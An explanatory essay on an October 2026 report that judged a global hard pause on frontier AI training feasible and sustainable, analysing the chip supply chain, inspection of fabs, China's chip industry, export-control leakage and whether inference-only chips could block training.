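# The October 2026 report that found a global pause on frontier AI training feasible and sustainable

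## What did the report conclude, and what debate did it enter?

In October 2026 an interdisciplinary research team published a report concluding that a global pause on training new frontier AI models is feasible and sustainable. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability that any model has reached. The team concluded that a pause could last ten years or longer if governments implement it well. Three of its members made the case to newspaper readers: the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all of the University of California, Berkeley. Their central proposal is a "hard pause", in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models but keep producing chips that can only run approved ones.

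Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) wrote a piece for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers around the world. Mexico's *Vanguardia* ran it in Spanish on 15 October as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Singapore's *Lianhe Zaobao* ran it in Chinese on 19 October as *暂停前沿AI研发可以如何实现*, roughly "How a pause in frontier AI development could be achieved".

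A second account of what is probably the same work appeared in November. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, an article for *Fortune*, David Krueger (2026) described a new research paper on a "hardwired" pause, which he had written with "a multidisciplinary team of 26 researchers". Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI. His article and the Berkeley authors propose the same plan, which is to end the production of training chips and build "inference-only" chips in their place. The Chinese term 硬性暂停, literally "hard pause", would also be a natural translation of "hardwired pause". These similarities suggest, but do not confirm, that Krueger's paper is the October report. The verdict "feasible and sustainable", the ten-year estimate and the condition attached to it come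 from the op-ed alone. The size of the team and an estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips come from Krueger, and apply to the October report only if the two are the same work.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

The proposal depends on the difference between two kinds of computing, training and inference. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word uses a small model, which is essentially a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the suggestions do too. During training, the model guesses each next word in a large body of text. A program compares each guess with the actual word, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word likelier. This repeats until the guesses are good, and the maker then installs the finished weights on the phone. During inference, which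 happens whenever the owner types, the phone puts the typed words through the formula and displays the result without changing the weights.

Frontier models go through the same two phases on a far larger scale. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

Engineers measure the effort in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and call the total the training compute. For models that learn from text, a common rule of thumb is:

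training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of words in the training text)

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train the model on one word. Putting the word through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two.

Training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion words would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,800 years, and 50,000 such chips working together at full speed would need 28 days. Producing one word of an answer would take 2 × 10¹² operations, or two thousandths of a second of computation on one chip. In practice, a model of this size needs several chips to hold its weights, and chips rarely run at full speed, but training it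 still takes far more computation than producing a word.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Today these chips can, in Krueger's words, "train or run any AI model", so a government that cut off their supply would eventually restrict the laboratories but also deprive hospitals and software firms of the AI they already use. The hard pause is an attempt to stop training without cutting off those uses, and it works only if engineers can separate training models from running them in the hardware itself.

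### The argument of the op-ed

Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who have warned that AI threatens humanity's existence. Others have gone further and called for a halt to the training of new frontier models. In their op-ed, Eichengreen and colleagues object that regulation of any kind, including self-regulation by the companies, is unlikely to work. They also argue that even if a pause were possible in principle, it would have almost no hope of lasting, because the United States and China are each so afraid of falling behind.

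The report found that a global pause is feasible and sustainable because frontier training depends on AI chips, and the supply chain for those chips is highly concentrated. A few firms perform steps that no one else can. A hard pause would use this bottleneck to stop production of chips capable of training. Manufacturers could still make chips that run approved models fast, because their design would make it impractical to train a new frontier model on them.

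Regulating what a handful of factories make requires far less monitoring or trust than regulating how laboratories behave, which means either knowing what happens inside thousands of data centers or relying on the laboratories' own accounts. This makes the first objection much weaker for chips not yet made. The objection applies as strongly as before to existing chips, since a laboratory could go on using any of them for training, so any hard pause has to deal with those chips separately.

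The harder objection is rivalry, because a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper on the verification of AI agreements, argues that a mutual promise of restraint answers this worry only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. The paper adds that if the world's stock of computing hardware keeps growing during a pause, a country that starts cheating later has more hardware to work with and catches up with the frozen frontier sooner. The time to respond therefore shrinks every year, even while everyone complies. A pause that ended the production of training chips would remove most of that growth, which is an advantage over a pause that relied on inspectors alone.

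Whether a pause would last also depends on the motive behind the rivalry. The op-ed's version of the objection is based on fear of being left behind. A government driven only by that fear would stay in a pause as long as it was confident that its rival was staying in too, and a world without new training chips ought to give it some of that confidence. A government that wants to win would leave once it saw an advantage in leaving, however well its rival behaved. Against such a government, a hard pause would have to rely on how difficult it would be for that government to rebuild what it had given up. Krueger seems to have this harder case in mind in claiming that the plan would work "without trusting China".

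Eichengreen and colleagues write that how long a pause could last depends on factors such as how fast AI training becomes more efficient. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, so a fixed stock of hidden chips becomes more useful every year. The ten-year estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the speed of research, and faster progress in training methods would shorten it.

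The authors do not recommend a pause. They leave that decision to policymakers, but write that policymakers should understand that a pause is feasible and, if implemented well, likely to be sustainable.

### Feasible, sustainable, desirable

Eichengreen and colleagues assert that a pause is feasible and sustainable, but take no side on whether it is desirable. Public debate about pausing AI often misses these distinctions. A pause is feasible if governments have the means to bring it about, sustainable if it would hold once in force against both secret cheating and open withdrawal, and desirable if the world would be better off with it than without it.

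People accept some of these claims and reject others. In the op-ed's version of the rivalry objection, a pause may be feasible in principle but would not last. A reader who expects new models to cure diseases within a few years could agree with every technical claim in the report and still oppose a pause. Krueger accepts all three claims and calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on which "the fate of humanity" may depend. If Krueger's paper is the October report, then at least one member of the team wants the policy that three others decline to recommend. This isn't inconsistent, since researchers can agree on whether a pause would work and still disagree on whether to have one.

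"Feasible" is ambiguous, because the means to pause may exist without an agreement to use them. In September, the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) judged safer AI technically feasible but described American laboratories as at odds with American authorities, and America as at odds with China. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Evidence about chip factories helps assess whether a pause is technically possible, but does little to settle whether the two governments would agree to one.

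Political feasibility can also change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats feasibility and desirability as the hard questions about any such restraint, and argues against ruling out extraordinary efforts. Its author expects that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and sees many precedents for effort on that scale once the will exists. If that is right, any judgment about whether a pause is politically possible, favorable or not, could go out of date within months.

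The claim that a pause would be sustainable depends on the condition that it is properly implemented. Unless someone specifies what that means, the claim can't be refuted, because if a pause collapsed in its third year, its defenders could always reply that governments had implemented it badly. The details to specify include what share of existing chips inspectors must find, which chips count as capable of training, and who checks the factories. These details also affect whether a pause is desirable, since one that failed early might be worse than none if it gave the lead to whoever had cheated first. Policymakers who take up the op-ed's invitation to decide for themselves will have to judge how long a pause would hold before they can say whether they want one.

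### From June to October 2026

By the time the op-ed appeared, the leading AI companies had been talking about slowing down for four months. Anthropic opened that discussion on 4 June with "When AI Builds Itself", a document on the prospect of AI systems doing the research that produces their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Its evidence, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, included that models could handle only tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, while later ones worked reliably on tasks of about 12 hours. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet released, had made a 52-fold improvement in a test of speeding up code, and that a skilled human researcher typically needs four to eight hours for a gain of that size. The company proposed a mechanism through which leading laboratories could slow or pause frontier training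 together to gain time for safety work. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then asked the US government for something similar in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later counted over 1,300. It asks the government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let countries deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. According to IFP's analysts, the letter claims that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that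 building the option to pace development is a good way to address those risks.

Pacing is a broader idea than pausing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A pause is the extreme case, in which development is delayed indefinitely or by a fixed number of years. The broader term was useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's drafters for avoiding "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a call to intervene now. This separation allowed employees to sign without believing that it was already time to intervene.

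Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the usual explanation for why employees turned to the government instead of relying on their employers to slow down, which was that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. The op-ed's second objection has the same structure, with two governments in place of the companies.

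OpenAI briefly paused some of its training on its own. Its models had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that several outside experts believed the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. In August, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, the company cited the incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller training runs continued. This is some evidence that a company can stop a training run when it chooses to, but weak evidence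 for a decade-long global pause, since OpenAI set the terms itself and could resume whenever it liked.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on Saturday 12 September. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. The three-step plan included admitting outside evaluators into the companies and working with government on safety standards. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, observed that none of the steps would slow development much on its own. Amodei also promised in the essay that progress would "still seem fast".

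By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a commentator's newsletter, which also counted Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that a hard pause would phase out, was against it. The following Tuesday, Huang shared a conference program with Amodei in San Francisco and advised the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to a *Guardian* report relayed by Slashdot in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Others doubted the motives of those who had agreed. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, raised the question of whether the proposal was a safety pause or a strategic retreat.

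Some politicians wanted more than the companies offered. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Krueger recalls that many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise.

When the October report came out, the public had heard much more about slowing down AI than about how to enforce a slowdown. Anthropic had asked for an option to slow down, and the employees had asked for tools to do it. The September plan relied largely on companies giving evaluators access and cooperating with one another. The hard pause could be one of the missing tools, though it is much blunter than what most of the July signatories had asked for. It would act on the chipmaking industry, whose most prominent executive had just come out against any slowdown.

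Amodei was not persuaded. In an essay of 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). But a week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China.

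## Why would a pause work through the chip supply chain?

Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled researchers and chips. A government could try to restrict any of these, but the first three are hard to control. Anyone who has the data, algorithms or a finished model can copy them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deleted a dangerous model could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

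Few people can advance the frontier, and researchers can't be copied. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret program unnoticed. But inspectors would have to interview researchers regularly to know what they were working on, and a state might keep inspectors out of its classified programs even if it had nothing to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the skills may not stay rare as more people enter the field and more knowledge becomes public.

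Limits on chips restrain the training of AI models far more than their use. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run afterwards. The limits therefore come too late for a dangerous model that already exists, since a small hidden cluster could run it. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that hardware is the only physical chokepoint (a step in a supply chain that only one or a few firms can perform), because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are stolen or leaked.

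### From design to data center

An AI chip is assembled from several pieces of silicon called dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's output, describes Nvidia's Blackwell as two large logic dies joined to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The logic dies do the arithmetic, and the memory supplies the data. No single company makes all of these parts.

Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factories, or fabs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Google, AMD and Amazon are the other large designers. Chip design is hard to control because a design is a file and other firms could create their own.

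A fab prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across, by lithography. A machine projects light onto the wafer in a pattern set by a plate called a mask. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it delivered about fifty a year in the mid-2020s. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, puts their price at $200 million each. The Dutch government requires permits to export them.

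TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. A wafer spends about three months in the fab and goes through hundreds of steps. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which argues for controls on fabs, points out that no single employee knows how to do all of this. A competitor therefore can't acquire the skill by hiring a few people. Even TSMC needs years to add a site. It announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024.

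Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They stack memory dies and connect the layers. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, finds no current alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, and most of the world's AI computing power ends up in relatively few large data centers.

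### Which step would stop the most?

In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, according to figures in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the environmental burden of AI-generated video. Most of the remaining logic goes into phones, computers and other products. Halting advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory production would therefore affect almost only AI, while halting advanced logic production would also stop the production of phones. The 12 percent share is likely to rise considerably as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer processes.

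The steps also differ in how soon a halt would take effect and in what would slip past it:

| Step | Who performs it | When a halt would cut AI chip output | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | After years, since fabs would keep using the machines they have | Chips printed with older machines |
| Advanced logic | Almost entirely TSMC | After about three months, when unfinished wafers run out | Chinese fabs |
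| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | When stockpiles run out | Chinese HBM, and chips designed for slower memory |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Within weeks | Chinese packaging, and simpler packages |

Closing TSMC altogether would stop the most production, because it performs two of the four steps. Closing only its packaging lines would stop nearly as many AI chips, and sooner, with little effect on the phone industry. Also halting HBM production would make those lines harder to replace, because a new packaging plant elsewhere would have no memory to attach. Doing both would require the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Stopping ASML's deliveries would have little effect at first, but would prevent anyone from building new leading-edge capacity later.

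PauseAI points out that EUV machines have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways "the Pause button is already built". The kill-switches would be a very crude way to pause AI, because the same machine can print AI chips one week and phone processors the next, and switching it off would stop both. A hard pause has to be more selective, because the fabs would stay open and make inference-only chips, which may need the same memory and packaging as other AI chips. The rule would apply to chip designs, so inspectors would have to know which designs a factory was making.

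### Checking that production has stopped

Koopmanschap and Barten describe controls that they consider sufficient today. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. By default, governments would not let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the group of participating countries. Any fab that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. If these controls failed, governments could halt all production, since there are only a handful of sites to close.

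A hard pause would depend on some measures that have received less attention than others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Six included tracking chip production, but only three included inspecting fabs and only two included export controls on fab equipment.

Inside a fab, inspectors could start by checking the masks. Every chip design needs its own set, so they could compare the masks in use with those for approved designs, then cut open a sample of finished chips to confirm the match. They would also have to count wafers. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026, at two logic dies each, need about 12 million dies. A wafer holds roughly 60 of these dies, so the year's production takes about 200,000 wafers, before allowing for faulty dies. A secret cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 3,300 wafers, or 1.7 percent of the total.

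If AI still took about an eighth of advanced logic, as in 2025, the missing wafers would be only around 0.2 percent of everything the logic fabs made, a small amount to hide in the output of a factory that looked honest. The same cluster would also need 800,000 stacks of HBM and 100,000 large packages. Few other products use either, so inspectors would be more likely to notice a diversion at the memory and packaging plants than by counting wafers. Inference-only chips would make this harder if they used the same parts, because their legal production would help hide a diversion.

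Lithography machines are easier to count than wafers. ASML knows where it delivered each EUV machine, and owners rely on it for maintenance and replacement parts. An order for parts from an unexpected address would suggest that someone had moved a machine, and a machine cut off from parts would eventually stop working. Older lithography machines are harder to track because there are many more of them and they are sold second-hand.

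*AI Breakout Time*, another LessWrong post, cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a precedent. Under that agreement, inspectors monitored the manufacture of centrifuge parts as well as the enrichment plants, which is similar to tracking lithography parts. The post argues that the agreement broke down for political reasons that had little to do with how the inspections were designed. This is a fair defense of the inspections, but it also shows that an agreement can fail even when its inspections are good.

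Cheap monitoring would help a pause last. In the worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where computing hardware keeps growing during the pause, two rivals have reason to cooperate for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it leaves them no reason to cooperate even at the start. Monitoring factories instead of data centers should keep the cost down, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what should happen once inspectors find a violation, both of which would affect the cost.

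### Could a country build a secret fab?

Krueger calls making chips in secret "extremely difficult" because the process is so complex. Part of the difficulty is buying the equipment unnoticed. An EUV machine fills about 40 freight containers and comes from a company with only a few customers, so a secret buyer would stand out.

A secret fab would also have to produce chips that work. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a die, and large dies are more likely to contain a flaw. A simple model of the yield, the share of dies that work, is:

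yield ≈ e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area in square centimeters)

For a die of 8 square centimeters, about the size of those in Nvidia's chips, a mature process with 0.1 defects per square centimeter gives a yield of 45 percent. At one defect per square centimeter, a plausible rate for an inexperienced team, only about three dies in 10,000 would work. Designers can raise the yield by including spare circuits, or by using smaller dies and joining more of them together. But defect rates fall mostly through practice on many thousands of wafers, and production on that scale is hard to hide.

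Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today and expect this to hold for some years. But they expect better training methods to reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, at which point a smaller and simpler fab could be enough. They expect hidden stocks of old chips to become the main problem before covert fabs do, because a fab would be larger and easier to find than a room full of existing chips.

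This all assumes a country that starts from nothing, and China already has fabs, engineers and lithography machines.

### China's separate supply chain

China's leading AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of their logic dies, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is beginning to supply HBM. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines. It can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production, raises costs and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

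Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. To compare chips of different speeds, it converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also reports this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, saying that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a rise of about 26 times would match what Nvidia ships in 2026.

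Memory limits Huawei most. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and it models the stockpile as running out this year. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The remaining 750,000 probably use a slower kind of memory instead, which would leave them outside any halt that relies on HBM. Huawei designed these slower-memory chips for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. But like prefill, training does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it moves, so slower memory alone would not rule out using the chips for training.

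The shortage also shows in Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Using satellite images and public documents, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated in November that the site's chips could draw up to 286 megawatts. They put its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had also put its plans to sell AI chips abroad on hold because it had few to spare.

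Comparisons with Nvidia are reassuring for American export policy but less so for a pause. Nvidia would make no training chips during a pause, so the important question would be whether Huawei makes enough for a frontier training run. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 225,000 of Nvidia's average chips for that year, enough for two clusters of more than 100,000 each. The real figure is lower, because Huawei's software is less mature and its chips spend more time idle. Even half the paper figure would be enough for a cluster at the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

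Chinese companies have already tried training at scale on domestic hardware. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The claim is believable given the speed of Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, as fast as the chips in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model. Training on 50,000 of them would therefore take the same four weeks at full speed, or twelve weeks at a third of that speed.

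A pause that stopped TSMC and its suppliers but not China's chipmakers would make Huawei the world's largest producer of training chips. The halt would therefore have to include SMIC and CXMT, with inspectors in their plants. Krueger's claim that the plan works "without trusting China" is plausible if it means that inspectors would check China's compliance, but not if it means that China need not take part.

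### How long would the chokepoint last?

If China refused to join a pause or later left it, the countries that supply its chipmakers would have some leverage over it for as long as Chinese industry lagged behind. Epoch AI expects the lag to shrink first in memory. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. After that, the main limit becomes the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

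Lithography should take longer. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. That would leave SMIC unable to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometer-class process allows until at least the end of the decade. Huawei hopes to get around this limit by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030.

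On these estimates, the memory chokepoint would be much weaker by 2028, and the lithography chokepoint some time after 2030. The forecasts cover only the first few years of a pause that ran from 2027 to 2037. A hard pause would not stop China from developing better lithography, since phones and computers also need advanced chips. By the early 2030s, China might be able to make modern training chips entirely on its own.

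If China made its own chipmaking machines, inspectors could still check its factories as effectively as they could check those using Dutch machines, so a pause that China was keeping could continue. But China could resume production sooner if it left. At the start of a pause, a government that expelled the inspectors would have only slow chips and scarce memory. Ten years later, it might have a complete domestic industry that had been making legal chips throughout the pause and needed only to change the masks to make banned ones. Supply-chain concentration is therefore good evidence that governments could start a hard pause in the next few years, but much weaker evidence that they could sustain it for ten years.

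### What export controls show about leakage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results suggest how a production halt might leak. When investigators took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. In 2026 it was still building new chips with the last of its Samsung memory, which dated from the end of 2024, when the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Governments that announced a halt a year in advance could expect every buyer to stockpile too.

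Chinese companies also found ways around the controls that did not involve making chips. Parekh lists three: smuggling Nvidia chips into China, renting them in data centers just outside it, and distillation, which means training Chinese models on the answers of American ones. In November 2026, the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three at once. Renting is a particular problem for rules based on borders, since the chip never enters the country whose engineers use it. Under a global ban on making training chips, there would be no new ones to rent, although people could still rent old ones.

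Governments can also weaken controls by loosening export rules, and a single such decision could do as much damage as years of smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Each H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

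Export controls have had a large effect despite smuggling. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China produced, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A production halt should allow less smuggling than export controls do. Under export controls, Nvidia still makes millions of chips a year, and a small fraction of them is enough to fill a secret data center. Under a hard pause, smugglers could draw only on chips made before the halt, any that escaped the inspectors, and inference-only chips, which Krueger argues would be useless for advancing the frontier even if someone stole them.

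## Can a chip run approved models but not train new ones?

Eichengreen and colleagues would permit fast chips for running approved models, as long as the chips' design made it impractical to train a new frontier model. Krueger describes chips built only to run approved models.

These descriptions would allow different chips. Nobody could train a frontier model in a reasonable time on chips with very slow links between them, so such chips might fit the op-ed's description. But they could run unapproved models as well as approved ones. A software lock could restrict a chip to approved models, but a thief who broke the lock could use the chip for training, and Krueger wants chips that are useless for advancing the frontier even when stolen. A chip with a model's weights built into its circuits comes closest to fitting both descriptions. Krueger's word "hardwired" suggests this design, since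 engineers call a function hardwired when the circuits perform it without software, but the word could also refer to a permanent limit on memory or links.

### What training needs from the hardware

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so a chip that does arithmetic fast enough for one is usually fast enough for the other. Training and inference differ in how much data the chips store, how often they overwrite it, how precise the numbers are and how much data the chips exchange.

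Inference needs the weights and a working memory of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache. Training needs several more numbers for every weight. After a batch of text has gone through the model, the training program works backward through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradients from a single batch are noisy. Adam, a widely used training method, therefore keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In simplified form, it then applies this rule:

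new weight = old weight − step size × (average gradient ÷ √average squared gradient)

Engineers call the two averages the optimizer state. A common scheme stores some of these numbers in 16 bits (two bytes) and others in 32 bits (four bytes). For a model with one trillion weights, the memory adds up as follows:

| What training stores | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
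| Gradients | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Average squared gradients | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| All of these | 16 | 16 terabytes |

Training also has to keep many of each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass, while inference can discard most of them immediately. The finished model takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 0.5 terabytes if engineers round each weight to 4 bits.

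Training also overwrites every weight in memory at each step. If each step uses 20 million words, a run on 20 trillion words has a million steps.

Training needs the precise copy because each step changes the weights so little. A common 16-bit format can represent 0.5 and about 0.5039 but nothing in between. If a training step adds 0.00001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5, and the weight is still 0.5 after a thousand such steps. With 32 bits, it would reach 0.51. Inference doesn't change the weights, so it can use coarser numbers. But limiting a chip to coarse numbers is a weak barrier to training, because software can combine several of them into a precise one, and engineers already do much of the arithmetic of training in 8 bits or fewer.

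Links between chips matter more. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, the chips work in parallel within each training step, but every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Suppose the 50,000 chips in the earlier example form 50 groups of 1,000, each with a complete copy of the trillion-weight model. Each chip handles a billion weights and has to combine its gradients with those of its counterparts in the other 49 groups, which means sending about 4 gigabytes per step. The arithmetic for a step takes 2.4 seconds. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, typical of an AI data center, sends the 4 gigabytes in 0.08 seconds. A 1-gigabit-per-second link, similar to a good home internet connection, takes 32 seconds, so the exchanges alone would stretch a four-week run to more than a year.

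### Inference chips already on the market

Chipmakers already sell chips specialized for inference. To write each token (a word or piece of a word), an ordinary AI chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads 8,601 gigabytes a second, according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a Chinese trade article. Two of them could hold the 0.5-terabyte model, but reading all its weights once would take 29 milliseconds, which limits an answer to about 34 tokens a second. Models that use only some of their weights for each token run faster. Engineers call the limit set by memory speed the memory wall, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys chips designed to get around it.

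Chips such as Google's TPU 8i are better at inference than at training, but they can do both. Holding the 16 terabytes of training state would take 56 TPU 8i chips, a small number for a data center. The 8i's memory is rewritable and its multipliers work on any numbers, so Google sells a separate training chip, the TPU 8t, more for cost and speed than because the 8i can't train.

Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and keeps the weights in fast memory on the wafer. Each wafer has only 44 gigabytes. *Cerebrasが「3兆パラメータ級」を回すやり方を分解してみる* (technews, 2026) describes how the company says it would run Kimi K3, a Chinese model with about three trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. Of these, 69 layers need little working memory and fit two to a wafer. The other 24 need a wafer each because they store a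 growing cache for every conversation. The model therefore occupies 59 wafers. The weights stay in place, and the data sent between wafers is mainly intermediate results, which travel over Ethernet in about two microseconds per hop.

Cerebras also sells its wafers for training, with the weights in separate memory units that send them to the wafer one layer at a time. Training the same model would need 48 terabytes of memory, but this setup avoids having to fit it all on the wafers, which would take about 1,090 of them. Huxiu puts the speed of Cerebras' WSE-3 wafer at 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, 59 wafers would do as much arithmetic per second as about 7,400 chips from the earlier example, and could in principle train the trillion-weight model in just over six months.

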